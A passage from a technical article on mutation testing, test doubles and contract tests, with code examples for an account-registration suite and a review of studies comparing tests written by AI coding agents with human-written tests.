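- **Mutant 3 ran with data that hides it.** Both tests reach the check for duplicates, but their databases are empty, so the correct condition is false anyway. Registering the same address twice and expecting `DuplicateEmail` would kill both mutant 3 and mutant 4.
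- **Mutant 7 had a visible effect that no assertion checks.** The test runs line 7 and its mock mail client records the call, but nothing examines the record. An assertion about the mock would kill this mutant.

A reviewer can check any surviving mutant in the same order. If coverage shows that no test ran the mutated line, the suite needs a test that does. If a test did run it, the reviewer next compares the values after that line in the original and in the mutant. If the values are the same, either the tests need different data or the mutant is equivalent to the original. If they differ, the difference either disappears later or reaches a result that no assertion checks.

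Line coverage can mislead in the first step. In `if user and user.confirmed:`, Python doesn't evaluate `user.confirmed` when `user` is `None`, but a coverage tool still counts the line as run. If a mutant of `user.confirmed` survives, the cause then seems to be a weak assertion, even though the tests never evaluated that expression.

If tests only use a mock of a component, all the mutants in the real component survive. Suppose the real mail client has 20 valid mutants. The repaired login test uses a mock, so the client's code never runs and all 20 survive. Counting them along with the account code's 10 mutants lowers the score from 7 of 10 to 7 of 30, or 23%. Adding assertions about the mock wouldn't kill any of the 20, because only a test that runs the real client can detect changes to its code.

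Many tools hide this gap because they mutate only lines that the tests run. Such a tool would leave out mutant 4 and the 20 mutants in the mail client, and report a score of 7 of 9, or 78%. A reviewer should therefore check which files a score includes before comparing it with another score.

Killed mutants need checking too. Mutant 2 dies because `save()` raises an exception in the greeting test's setup, not because an assertion fails. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found an extreme case in jsoup, a library for reading web pages. The tests killed all 69 mutants of one method because each mutant crashed the program, yet no test failed when the researchers removed the method's entire body. The small mutations had made the method look perfectly tested, but removing the body, which takes much less computation, showed that no test depended on the method's effects.

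### Using low scores to find weak tests

Leith also examined whether low scores help a reviewer find defective tests. The study took the 25 tests from Extractor with the lowest scores on changed lines and the 25 with the lowest scores on all the code they ran. Eight tests were in both groups, leaving 42. AI agents then read each test and its surviving mutants, and checked suspected defects by altering the code and rerunning the test.

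Five of the 42 lowest-scoring tests (12%) were defective, compared with none of the 25 highest-scoring tests. If defects were unrelated to scores, all five would still fall among the lowest 42 about 9% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The same search found defects in 5 of 46 low-scoring tests in pandas and 1 of 50 in Django.

One of the defective tests killed none of the 11 mutants in its commit. The code under test accepts or rejects a number based on whether it exceeds a limit, but the test used a number so far from the limit that moving the limit didn't change the result. Like the wildcard in CrowdStrike's tests, the number looked reasonable and caused the right code to run.

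Most low scores had harmless explanations. For example, a test may check that a function returns nothing for an invalid input, so it never reaches the code for valid inputs. Mutants in that code survive even though the test works as intended.

A middling score can also hide a defect. One Extractor test killed 57% of the 37 mutants in its commit, but the function under test had separate branches for lower-case and upper-case letters, and the test ran only the upper-case one. Thirty-five of the mutants were in the surrounding code. The one in the upper-case branch was killed and the one in the lower-case branch survived, so a reviewer could learn more from that survivor than from the percentage.

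Having agents read and grade the tests produced fewer false alarms than reverting fixes did. The agents rated 19 tests as having weak assertions, and manual analysis confirmed a defect in all 19. But they missed some defective tests that the other checks found, including four of the five with low scores.

### Whether mutation score predicts real faults

Mutants are useful evidence only if tests that kill them also find the mistakes programmers really make. Researchers have tested this in two ways, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

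Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real faults from five Java programs and created 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took the developers' test suite from before the fix and added one test that exposed the fault. If the added test also killed mutants that the old suite had missed, they called the fault "coupled" to those mutants.

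Existing mutation operators produced matching mutants for 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger operators, and the remaining 17% had no matching mutants. Suites that killed more mutants also found more real faults, and this relationship was stronger than the one for statement coverage. It was also independent of coverage. In 258 of the 480 pairs of suites, the added test didn't increase coverage, which made it possible to separate the two effects.

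Papadakis and colleagues (2018) raised the same objection about suite size to mutation score that researchers had already raised to coverage. According to Leith's summary, when they compared suites of equal size, mutation score correlated only weakly with the detection of real faults. The suites with the highest scores still tended to find more faults than the average suite of the same size.

The two findings are compatible. Just and colleagues show that a test for a real fault usually kills additional mutants. Papadakis and colleagues show that the total mutation score is a poor predictor of real fault detection when two suites have the same number of tests. Chen and colleagues' criticism of comparing random suites of equal size also applies here, because developers don't choose their tests at random.

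Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in tests written by AI models. With three tests per suite, models whose tests had higher average mutation scores also found more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.70. But among suites from the same model, the correlation was weak.

The dispute matters less when a reviewer compares two versions of the same suite. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) points out that suite size can't explain a difference between two runs with the same tests. For example, the login suite contains two tests both before and after the repair. The objection does apply to the paper's comparison of a suite of 4 tests with one of 81, so the paper also reports kills per test.

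There is no established mutation score above which a suite is good enough, and tools differ in which mutants they create and count. The score is therefore better for checking whether a repair helped than for ranking projects.

### Mutation testing in Google's code reviews

Google's developers use mutation testing without calculating a score. The company's code has about 2 billion lines, and its computers run more than 500 million tests a day, so mutating everything would be too expensive. Petrović and colleagues also found that a percentage didn't tell developers what to do next. Their system instead shows individual survivors to the author and reviewers of a change:

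1. When a developer submits a change for review, the system measures which of the changed lines the tests run.
2. It skips code that rarely produces useful mutants, such as log messages and timeouts.
3. It creates at most one mutant in each remaining line, preferring operators that developers found useful in similar code.
4. It runs the relevant tests on each mutant and shows a selection of the survivors as comments, with a limit of seven times the number of files in the change.
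5. The developer can add a test or mark the mutant as "Not useful". A reviewer can click "Please fix" to request a test.

The second step made the system usable. Developers at first judged only 15% of the mutants they saw to be useful. After six years of feedback and more than a hundred rules for skipping code, that share had risen to 89%. Rules for log messages, timing and configuration settings brought most of this improvement. Developers gave explicit feedback on only about 3% of the mutants they saw, so the 89% probably reflects the opinions of a minority of users.

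By 2021, more than 24,000 developers on over 1,000 projects had used the system. It had created 16.9 million mutants for 776,740 changes and shown 2.1 million of them. About 12.5% of the mutants survived. That figure isn't comparable with the scores above, because the system doesn't create mutants in untested lines or in code that developers rarely test.

A second study by Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, looked at whether the comments changed how people write tests. It compared files whose developers saw mutants with files whose developers saw only line coverage. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed along with it (rank correlation 0.9). For files with coverage reports alone, the correlation was −0.24.

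New mutants in a file were also less likely to survive if its developers had seen mutants there before. This suggests that the tests had become stronger in general, not just against the mutants developers had been shown. But projects chose whether to use the system, and teams that volunteer for mutation testing may already care more about tests.

The same study examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed. For 1,043 of them, or 70%, the old tests missed at least one mutant of the faulty code that the test added with the fix caught. Developers could have used that mutant to find the bug before it reached the code base, but only if someone had seen it and written the right test. For this analysis, the researchers created every possible mutant, while the review system creates one per line. They consider one enough because tests usually catch either all of a line's mutants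 or none.

The researchers read 50 of the bugs in the other 30% to find out why they had no such mutant. Stronger or additional operators might have helped in 27 cases. There was no obvious operator for the other 23, for example because the mistake was in a configuration or the specification. Mutation testing starts from the code as written, so it can show whether tests would detect a departure from that code, but not whether the programmer chose the right behaviour.

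## Replacing shortcuts with tests that run the real path

After a reviewer finds code that no test checks, the programmer usually starts the repair with the fixture. For each of the code's dependencies, the programmer decides whether the test can use the real component.

### Choosing what to use for each dependency

The options below run from most to least realistic, and the programmer should take the first that is practical:

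| Option | When to use it | Speed | Upkeep | Unstable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real component | It is fast, repeatable and easy to set up | Fast | Very little | Rare |
| Real component in a disposable container | The team can run its own copy, for example of a database | Seconds to start, or many minutes for a large system | Matching production's version and settings, resetting data | Some, from start-up and timing |
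| Fake with contract tests | The real one is slow, expensive or run by someone else, and many tests need it | Fast | High, because someone has to write the fake and update it | Rare, except when the contract tests run on the real component |
| Recorded responses | The code mainly reads data that would be hard to fake | Fast | Regular new recordings | Rare until a recording expires |
| Mock or stub | The test needs a particular error or has to count calls | Fast | Grows with every test that repeats the same assumption | Rare |

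The account tests use `User` directly because it is ordinary code. They run the database in a container, an isolated environment that a computer can start for a test run and then throw away. The mail client would send messages to real people, so the tests use a fake one.

No fixed limit determines when a real component is too slow. Trenk and Bly suggest that an extra second per test may be fine for five tests but not for 500. In borderline cases, they start with the real component and replace it only when the delay becomes a problem. If a real component is hard to construct because it needs many other objects, they recommend building it with the same code that production uses.

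Containers become harder to use when a system has many services. *How we use Hermetic Ephemeral Test Environments at Google* (2023), a talk by a Google engineer at the testing conference ICST, reports that disposable environments made integration tests much more stable, but that complex ones can take 10 to 30 minutes to start. Google therefore keeps some environments running in advance and replaces slow components with test doubles. Tests may also need a lot of data. A test copy of Google Earth, for example, could need terabytes of maps.

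Mocks come last because they depend most on one programmer's beliefs. In *Larger Testing*, another chapter of Google's book, Graves points out that the engineer who writes a mock usually didn't write the real component and may misunderstand it. Mocks are still best for simulating rare errors and counting calls, as in the test of Django's file cache.

### What tests with a real database cost

The usual argument for replacing the database in tests is speed. Leach disputes this in *Don't mock the database* with figures from Crunchy Data, which sells PostgreSQL services and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In May 2025, its suite of 4,876 tests ran in about 23 seconds. The tests created 18,132 database records. Inserting a fairly complex record took about 100 microseconds, so inserting all of them one after another at that rate would take less than two seconds.

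Two companies that don't sell databases report slower but still usable suites. ClassDojo (2024), which makes an app for schools, runs its full backend suite in under six minutes on a developer's computer, with MySQL, MongoDB, Redis and memcached in containers. *Slow database test fallacy* (Heinemeier Hansson, 2014) reports that at the project-management service Basecamp, 3,333 assertions that all used the database took 80 seconds, and the whole suite took four and a half minutes.

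To reach this speed, ClassDojo's engineers restore only the tables that a test has changed, because resetting the data between tests takes longest. They also run tests in parallel and give each process its own copy of the databases. Basecamp's tests instead roll back a transaction after each test, which is very fast but hides faults in code that waits for a commit.

None of these companies timed the same suite with and without a real database, so the figures don't show how much time a mock would save. *Context and Trust* also cautions that Basecamp is a relatively small application with a small team. The test suite at Keygen, a software-licensing company, takes just over two hours on a single processor core, mostly because of authorisation tests and tests of the whole system.

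Many tests can avoid the database without replacing it. *Things you might not need in your tests* (Richard, 2025) gives the example of a method that extracts the first name from a user's full name. A test of that method can create the user in memory without saving it.

Tests that use a real database can still rely on seeded state. Crunchy Data's test helpers, for example, insert records without running the application code that normally creates them.

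### Keeping a fake in line with the real component

A fake becomes what *Fast tests for slow services* calls a "verified fake" when it passes the same contract tests as the real component. Here is one for the website's mail client, which rejects addresses without an @ sign:

```python
class FakeMailer:
    def __init__(self):
        self.sent = []
    def send_welcome(self, address):
        if "@" not in address:
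            raise InvalidAddress(address)
        self.sent.append(address)

def check_mailer(mailer, recipients):
    mailer.send_welcome("Ada@Example.com")
    assert recipients() == ["Ada@Example.com"]
    with pytest.raises(InvalidAddress):
        mailer.send_welcome("ada")

def test_fake_mailer():
    mailer = FakeMailer()
    check_mailer(mailer, lambda: mailer.sent)

@pytest.mark.nightly
def test_real_mailer(mail_server):
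    check_mailer(Mailer(mail_server.address), mail_server.recipients)
```

The fixture `mail_server` starts a mail server in a container that stores messages instead of delivering them. The process has four steps:

1. The programmer writes the behaviour that other code relies on as a function that accepts either client, here `check_mailer()`.
2. The fake goes through these checks on every change, which takes almost no time.
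3. The real client goes through them every night and whenever someone changes `Mailer`.
4. If only the real client fails, the programmer corrects the fake and reruns all the tests that use it. Any new failures show which production code has to change.

If `send_welcome()` gains a required `language` argument, `test_real_mailer` fails, and the programmer knows that the fake is out of date.

Contract tests cannot cover some errors. For example, nobody can reliably make a real server lose its connection at the right moment, so a test double that simulates this remains unverified.

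According to Trenk and Bly, the team that owns the real component should also write the fake and run the contract tests, because it knows when the behaviour changes. The work is justified only if enough other teams will use the fake. If the owners decline, the users can put all their calls to the component into one class and write a fake of that class. This fake needs only the features they use.

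Users of another company's service normally have to run the tests themselves. *Contract Test* (2011), from Martin Fowler's website, recommends running them on a schedule based on how often the service changes, and once a day is often enough. A failure needn't block a release as an ordinary test failure does, but someone has to investigate it. The article also suggests giving the supplier a copy of the tests so that it can find a breaking change before releasing it.

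### Recorded responses with an expiry date

A recording is a real response that a programmer saves to a file and replays in tests. It is more reliable than a handwritten stub because the service returned it at least once, but it can become outdated. In an example from Speedscale, which sells software for recording traffic, a delivery company renames the field `status` to `shipmentStatus`. The customer's program finds no status, so it treats no parcel as late and stops sending warnings. All its tests still pass because their saved responses contain the old name.

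Each recording should therefore include its date, and a test can enforce a limit:

```python
def test_shipment_recording_is_recent():
    recording = load_recording("shipment.json")
    assert date.today() - recording.date <= timedelta(days=30)
```

When this test fails, the programmer makes a new recording and reruns the suite. The thirty-day limit is only an example, and a service that changes every week needs a shorter one. Even a recent recording can be wrong if the service has changed since, so important services also need a scheduled contract test. That test should compare the format rather than the exact values, since a parcel's status will have changed.

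Recordings suit code that reads data better than code that changes it. A replay tool returns a saved "payment accepted" response whatever amount the program sends, unless it also checks the request. If it does check, a test can fail on correct code because times or random values in the new request differ from the recorded ones.

### Contracts between two services

When one company develops both sides of a connection, the program that sends requests (the consumer) can define what it needs from the program that answers them (the provider). Pact, an open-source tool for such consumer-driven contracts, works as follows, according to Pact's *How Pact works*:

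1. The consumer's developers describe a request and the minimum response they need.
2. In their test, the consumer sends the request to a mock server. If the request is as described, the server returns the described response, and the test checks that the consumer understands it.
3. Pact writes the request and response to a contract file, which the developers share with the provider's team, often through a server called a broker.
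4. The provider's team runs Pact on that file. Pact sends each request to the real provider and checks that the answer contains at least the required data.

The consumer's and provider's teams both have to take part. If only the consumer's developers run Pact, they have tested against an ordinary mock. Pact's *When to use Pact* therefore advises against the tool when the other team won't use it, and for public services whose users nobody can identify. With Spring Cloud Contract, according to Spring's documentation, consumers receive stubs that come from the provider and have already passed tests against the provider.

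Contract tests can also contain the shortcuts described earlier. Pact treats each request independently, so a login test doesn't first create a user. Instead, the provider's team sets up the state "user 123 exists", often by inserting a record. If the real registration code saves the user incorrectly, the login test still passes.

Pact also compares only responses, not side effects. A provider that returns "account created" without saving anything could fulfil the contract, so the provider's own tests have to check the database.

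Microsoft's *PACT Contract Testing* (2025) includes a sample contract that a provider could satisfy while returning the wrong order. The consumer requests order 88, but the sample response has the ID 1, and the rule checks only the ID's type. The consumer's own test asserts only that the order isn't null. Contracts are meant to check the format of a response, so a reviewer shouldn't mistake this for a test of the order system.

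Contracts can still replace some slower tests. In *Lessons learnt using contract testing in GOV.UK Pay* (2019), the developers of the British government's payment service report that they now write end-to-end tests for new features only when they can't avoid it. They recommend introducing contracts one piece at a time.

### Production code with an off switch

James Shore, in *Testing Without Mocks*, proposes a different solution. Tests use the production class, but the programmer gives it a second way to start, in which it can't communicate with the outside world. Shore calls such a class a "Nullable". A version of the mail client could look like this:

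```python
class Mailer:
    def __init__(self, smtp):
        self.smtp = smtp

    @classmethod
    def create(cls):
        return cls(smtplib.SMTP("mail.example.com"))

    @classmethod
    def create_null(cls):
        return cls(NullSMTP())

    def send_welcome(self, address):
        self.smtp.sendmail("hello@example.com", address, WELCOME)

class NullSMTP:
    def sendmail(self, sender, recipient, message):
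        return {}
```

`FakeMailer` replaces the whole mail client, whereas `create_null()` replaces only Python's mail library underneath it. A test of `register()` that uses `create_null()` therefore runs the real `send_welcome()`, and fails if that method gains a `language` argument. Shore also adds a way for tests to list the messages the client sent, rather than the function calls it made.

The small stub has to behave exactly like the library, so a few tests must use the real client with a real mail server. The other tests overlap, with those for `register()` running `Mailer` and those for `Mailer` checking how it uses the library. Shore expects these overlapping tests to replace nearly all broad tests and keeps only one or two that start the whole application.

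Shore names three costs:

- Programmers have to change production code, and often only tests use the changes.
- They have to write stubs of other people's libraries by hand.
- One fault can make many tests fail, because the tests run real dependencies.

In return, these tests run 100 to 1,000 times faster than tests with a mocking framework, according to Shore's own comparison. An off switch can also be useful in production, for example as a "dry run" option that shows what a command would do. But if someone leaves the switch on by mistake, the website sends no mail and reports no error, which is another reason to test the deployed configuration.

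### Creating records through the public entry point

The simplest replacement for a seeded row is a helper that calls the code users trigger:

```python
def registered_user(email):
    register({"email": email}, FakeMailer())
    return login(email)
```

Tests of other pages can call `registered_user("ada@example.com")`, and their users will always match what registration currently produces. But these tests all run the registration code, so they take longer and all fail if it breaks.

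Direct insertion makes sense when the normal route is long, for example when a test needs an order that a customer has paid for, received and returned. It is also the only way to create records that the current code no longer produces. Suppose the website stored email addresses with their capitals until someone added `.lower()` to `save()`. An old row for `Ada@Example.com` may still exist, and a test that inserts such a row can show that `login()` fails to find it.

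A team can keep direct insertion for speed if one test compares the shortcut with the real path. Suppose all the fast tests create users with a helper called `seed_user()`:

```python
def test_seeded_user_matches_registration():
    register({"email": "Ada@Example.com"}, FakeMailer())
    registered = db.find("ada@example.com")
    assert registered is not None
    db.clear()
    seed_user("ada@example.com")
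    assert db.find("ada@example.com") == registered
```

If registration starts marking new accounts as unconfirmed, the two rows differ and the test fails until someone updates `seed_user()`. The comparison has to exclude values that always differ, such as creation times.

This one slower test justifies any number of fast tests, as long as it runs in the same suite and they use the kind of record it compares. A seeded administrator, for example, needs a separate comparison.

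### The repaired account tests

The login test can now use the real path, with a real database in a container and the verified fake as its mail client:

```python
def test_registered_user_can_log_in():
    mailer = FakeMailer()
    register({"email": "Ada@Example.com"}, mailer)
    assert login("aDA@example.com") is not None
    assert login("bob@example.com") is None
    assert mailer.sent == ["Ada@Example.com"]

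def test_address_cannot_register_twice():
    mailer = FakeMailer()
    register({"email": "ada@example.com"}, mailer)
    with pytest.raises(DuplicateEmail):
        register({"email": "ADA@example.com"}, mailer)
    assert mailer.sent == ["ada@example.com"]
```

Ada registers and logs in with different capitalization in her address, so the test fails if either function stops normalizing the case. Bob's failed login rules out a `login()` that returns the first row it finds. The second test checks that a duplicate registration doesn't send a second message. Together with the greeting test, these two tests kill all ten mutants from the previous section.

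They still call `register()` directly, which skips the web form, the routing, the security token and the real mail client. One end-to-end test covers these:

```python
def test_new_user_journey(site, mail_server):
    site.submit("/register/", {"email": "Ada@Example.com"})
    assert mail_server.recipients() == ["Ada@Example.com"]
    page = site.submit("/login/", {"email": "aDA@example.com"})
    assert "Hello, ada@example.com" in page.text
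```

The `site` fixture starts the whole application with production settings, except for the addresses of the test database and mail server. `submit()` loads a page, fills in its form and sends it with the token. Using production settings matters because, according to Graves, configuration changes are the most common cause of Google's major outages, and unit tests can't check them.

### When broad tests are slow, unstable or hard to diagnose

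Many programmers have had bad experiences with tests like the last one. In *System tests have failed*, a developer of the e-mail service HEY reports losing far more time making browser tests work than the tests saved by catching bugs. HEY is removing most of its roughly 300 browser tests, but the developer would keep a top-level test that the application starts and works, because it catches configuration faults early. The account code needs only one such test.

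Some broad tests can bypass the browser. Graves recommends testing through a service's public API where it has one, because page layouts change often and browser tests are notoriously unreliable. Pirocanac (2021), on Google's testing blog, recommends covering most interactions with integration tests of a few components, since these start faster and fail less often for unrelated reasons. That leaves end-to-end tests for the most important things users do, such as registering.

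Slow tests also tend to be flaky, meaning they sometimes fail even though nobody has changed the code. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024), a study of the database system SAP HANA, found correlations of 0.74 and 0.79 between a test's average running time and its rate of flaky failures. Tests that needed several machines were less flaky than those on one, so complexity alone doesn't explain the failures. Some of this flakiness is easy to fix. In *Taming Timeout Flakiness* (2024), automatically adjusting the time limits of SAP HANA's tests cut flaky failures from timeouts by 80%, even though the median limit became 25% shorter.

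Finding the cause of a failure is harder. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues surveyed 116 developers for *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026). The developers said that diagnosing a failed integration test often took more than an hour and sometimes more than a day. The failing tests in the study had a median of 16 log files. An AI tool that reads these files found the cause of 64 of 71 failures. In the other seven, a crash had left some of the logs unsaved. In everyday use, the tool posted its answer after a median of 56 seconds.

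Narrow tests help here too. In *Test Pyramid*, Fowler advises programmers who find a bug with a broad test to reproduce it in a unit test before fixing it. Paltoglou and Zafeiris (2026), in *Augmenting unit test suites from integration tests*, automate a similar step for JavaScript. Their tool runs an integration test, records the calls between components and turns them into unit tests that check intermediate values. These tests narrow down where a fault is and can catch errors that don't show up in the final result.

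However, narrow tests can't completely replace broad ones. *Generating Class-Level Integration Tests Using Call Site Information* (2020) compared automatically generated unit tests with tests of how two Java classes work together, and each kind killed mutants that the other missed.

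## How tests written by AI coding agents compare with human tests

Coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and commit code with little supervision, now write many of the tests that reviewers have to judge. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

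Researchers disagree about whether tests written by AI coding agents are weaker than those written by humans. Some have counted mocks, some have measured how many faults the tests catch, and others have analysed the test code without running it.

### How often agents add mocks

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects, all of which contained files for configuring a coding agent. The researchers attributed a commit to an agent if its author or co-author line named one, most often Claude. Of the 48,563 commits attributed to agents, 23% added or changed tests, compared with 13% of the other commits.

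They then searched the test files for names containing words such as "mock", "stub", "spy", "fake" or "dummy". A commit counted as adding mocks if it introduced at least one new name of this kind:

| | Agent commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that add or change tests | 11,035 | 158,326 |
| Of these, commits that add mocks | 3,934 (36%) | 40,966 (26%) |

These totals combine all the projects, which can create a gap between agents and people even if there is none within each project. Suppose both groups add mocks in 40% of their test commits in project A and in 20% in project B. If agents make 90 of the 100 test commits in A but 10 of the 100 in B, they add mocks in 38% of their test commits overall, while people do so in 22%.

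Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other authors inside the same projects. In 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for other authors, an effect the researchers call negligible. In 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the medians were 36% and 28%, a small effect (Cliff's delta of 0.252). If there are no ties, this means that an agent share from a randomly chosen project would be higher than a randomly chosen share for other authors about 63% of the time.

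Even the remaining gap doesn't prove that agents use more mocks than humans for the same task. Larger commits are more likely to contain at least one mock, and the comparison doesn't adjust for commit size. Agents may also get different tasks than humans do.

The count also doesn't show whether a mock does any harm. Two of the paper's examples come from mlflow, a tool for managing machine-learning models. In one, a programmer wrote a small class called `DummyModel`, which the test stores and then downloads again with mlflow's real code. In the other, the test replaces the function `mlflow.evaluate` with a mock and checks only that another function called it once. The test with the dummy model skips very little real code, while the test with the mock skips everything `evaluate` does, but each commit counts once. When the researchers checked 100 of the detected commits by hand, 94 did add mocks.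 They didn't report how many mocks their search missed.

Hora and Robbes also found less variety in the agents' test doubles. Among 496 projects where agents had added mocks, names containing "fake" appeared in agent commits in 32% of projects and in other commits in 57%. The difference could matter because a good fake checks more than a stub or mock. But in many of these projects, people had made far more commits than agents, so they had more chances to use each word at least once. A double's name also doesn't reliably show what it does.

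### Recent Claude tests against Django and pandas

Leith compared the strength of individual tests using Extractor, the program for analysing Apple software, as the AI-written example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all of its code and tests over several weeks. Leith directed the work but gave no detailed instructions about testing, and nobody else reviewed the tests. In 78% of the episodes in which the model wrote or changed tests, nobody had directly asked it to. The code was never public, so the model can't have learned its tests during training.

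The human-written tests came from Django and pandas, whose tests normally pass a maintainer's review. Leith checked all three projects in the same way, by reverting the original fix, creating mutants and grading each test's design.

| Measure | Extractor | Django | pandas | Bound against Django | Bound against pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the fix is reverted | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
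| Mutants killed, changed lines | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% | 0.5 points | Extractor at least 2.4 points better |
| Mutants killed, all code the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 5.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Tests with a critical design defect | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.3 points | 3.2 points |

The last two columns contain non-inferiority bounds, which show how much worse Extractor could be without contradicting the data. In the reverted-fix check, 288 of Extractor's 298 tests failed as they should, as did 342 of Django's 350. Extractor is 1.1 percentage points behind, but another sample of tests would have given a slightly different figure. Leith estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which works roughly as follows:

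1. Draw 298 results at random from Extractor's and 350 from Django's, allowing the same result to appear more than once.
2. Subtract Django's success rate from Extractor's.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Find the value that only the lowest 5% of the differences fall below.

That value was about −3.3 points, so with 95% confidence, Extractor's true rate is no more than 3.3 points below Django's. This doesn't prove that the rates are equal. A 3.3-point gap would mean that about 33 more tests in every 1,000 miss the bug they were written for, and a reader still has to decide whether that matters.

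The full test suites also performed similarly. Extractor's suite killed 58.8% of 679 mutants, and the tests for a similarly sized part of Django killed 58.3% of a different set of 679.

This result is tentative for two reasons. The 234 Extractor tests in the changed-lines comparison came from only 48 commits, whereas Django and pandas supplied one test per commit. Tests from the same commit tend to resemble each other, so Extractor's sample provides less information than 234 independent tests would. The projects also do different things, and some code is easier to test.

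Extractor's tests compared less favourably on the design grades than on the other measures. AI agents graded each test, and Leith checked the critical defects by hand. Moderate defects affected 19.4% of Extractor's tests, compared with 12.9% in Django and 14.8% in pandas. The graders found moderate or critical weaknesses in the assertions of 43 Extractor tests (14%), 38 Django tests (11%) and 30 pandas tests (9%). They also found known bad patterns of at least moderate severity in 19 Extractor tests, compared with 3 in Django and 1 in pandas. These totals combine overly broad mocks with other bad patterns, such as assertions that can never fail.

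### Quay, AWX and older Claude models

Leith also looked for larger projects with recent AI-written tests and found two, both of which mix human and AI-written code. Quay stores container images, the packages used to start containers, and AWX automates administration tasks on computers. According to one of Quay's maintainers, Claude Code was given a ticket number and told to write both unit and integration tests, and it carried out the whole task. AWX's developers didn't reply to Leith's questions, so it's unclear how much they revised the tests.

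When Leith mutated all the code that each test runs, the Quay tests killed 44.8% of the mutants and the AWX tests killed 58.8%. The data ruled out a rate for Quay more than 7.8 points below Django's or more than 3.8 points below that of pandas. They also ruled out a lower rate for AWX than for either human project, although this comparison included only 50 AWX tests.

The design grades are more informative about fixtures, because the graders checked whether each test's setup created the situation that the test claimed to cover:

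| Tests | Author | Tests graded | Critical defects of any kind | Moderate or critical setup problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | People | 342 | 1.5% | 3 (0.9%) |
| pandas | People | 344 | 0.3% | 5 (1.5%) |
| Extractor | Sonnet 4.6 | 298 | 2.0% | 3 (1.0%) |
| AWX | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | 102 | 2.9% | 4 (3.9%) |
| Quay, newer tests | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 214 | 3.7% | 9 (4.2%) |
| Quay, older tests | Opus 4.5 and earlier | 233 | 10.3% | 20 (8.6%) |

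Setup problems were about four times as common in the newer Quay tests and in AWX as in Extractor or Django. The numbers are small, and the difference may come from the projects. Quay and AWX are both services that work with many other systems, which probably makes fixtures harder to write. Leith didn't grade any human tests from these two projects, so the table can't separate the effect of the author from that of the project.

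The two rows for Quay are easier to compare because they come from the same project. Critical defects fell from 10.3% to 3.7% between the older and newer models, and the rate of setup problems halved. Leith's conclusion that AI-written tests are no weaker applies only to Claude 4.6 and later, and only to Python.

### New test suites for 240 projects

Pasternak and colleagues deleted the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three agents write complete new suites. The projects were split equally among Python, C++ and Rust, and each had at most about 10,000 lines of code. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Cursor with Grok 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

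The agents could run their tests but had no internet access. The researchers also changed names in the code and removed most documentation to make the models less likely to reproduce tests from memory. In some runs, Codex's model still named the library it was testing, so these changes didn't fully disguise the projects.

| Average per project | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
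| Mutation score | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Line coverage | 93% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| Vacuous-test rate | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Mutation score, small projects | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Mutation score, large projects | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The agents' mutation scores averaged 14.7 points higher than those of the human suites (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 17.4). There was no reliable difference in the vacuous-test rate, which is the share of tests that still pass when every function body is a stub. The agents' rate averaged 0.5 points lower, but the interval runs from 3.6 points lower to 2.6 points higher. Codex wrote fewer vacuous tests than people did, while Claude Code and Cursor wrote more.

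The agents' lead shrank as the projects grew. It averaged 17.6 points on projects with up to 1,000 lines and 8.3 points on those with 5,000 to 10,000 lines, where Codex scored slightly below the human suites. All these projects are small by commercial standards, so the results don't show how the agents would compare on a project with a million lines.

Much of the lead seems to come from the number of tests. Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many as the human developers. Each of its tests covered an average of 2.2 lines of production code, compared with 8.5 for a human test and 11.6 for a Codex test. Counting killed mutants per test would exaggerate the difference, because each project had at most 120 mutants. A suite of 300 tests that killed all 120 would average only 0.4 kills per test.

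It matters little for trust in a suite whether 50 or 300 tests catch the faults, but many of the extra tests may be redundant, and someone has to maintain them. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) gives an idea of how much overlap is possible. The study ran mutants against tests that agents had added while resolving real issues in Python projects. Depending on the comparison, only 4% to 9% of all the mutants were killed by the agents' tests but missed by the other suites.

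The human suites also weren't a demanding standard. Pasternak and colleagues told the agents to cover error paths and edge cases and to avoid tests that assert nothing. The projects' developers had no such instructions and probably stopped when they considered the tests good enough. The researchers expect that the agents' lead would be smaller against large companies' tests.

The study also provides little evidence about mocks. The researchers chose C++ projects without external dependencies, so the tests rarely had a database, mail client or web service to replace. They didn't count mocks in any of the three languages. A high mutation score for a library that calculates or parses things doesn't show how the same agent would test a registration form.

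### What agents know when they write tests

In Pasternak's experiment, the agents could read the finished code. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a detailed description of what a program should do. Their benchmark covers 165 command-line programs, with a median of about 7,000 lines of code. For each program, an AI agent had created an average of 74 mutants, each violating a single requirement.

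| Model | Mutants killed | Tests that pass on the correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% |
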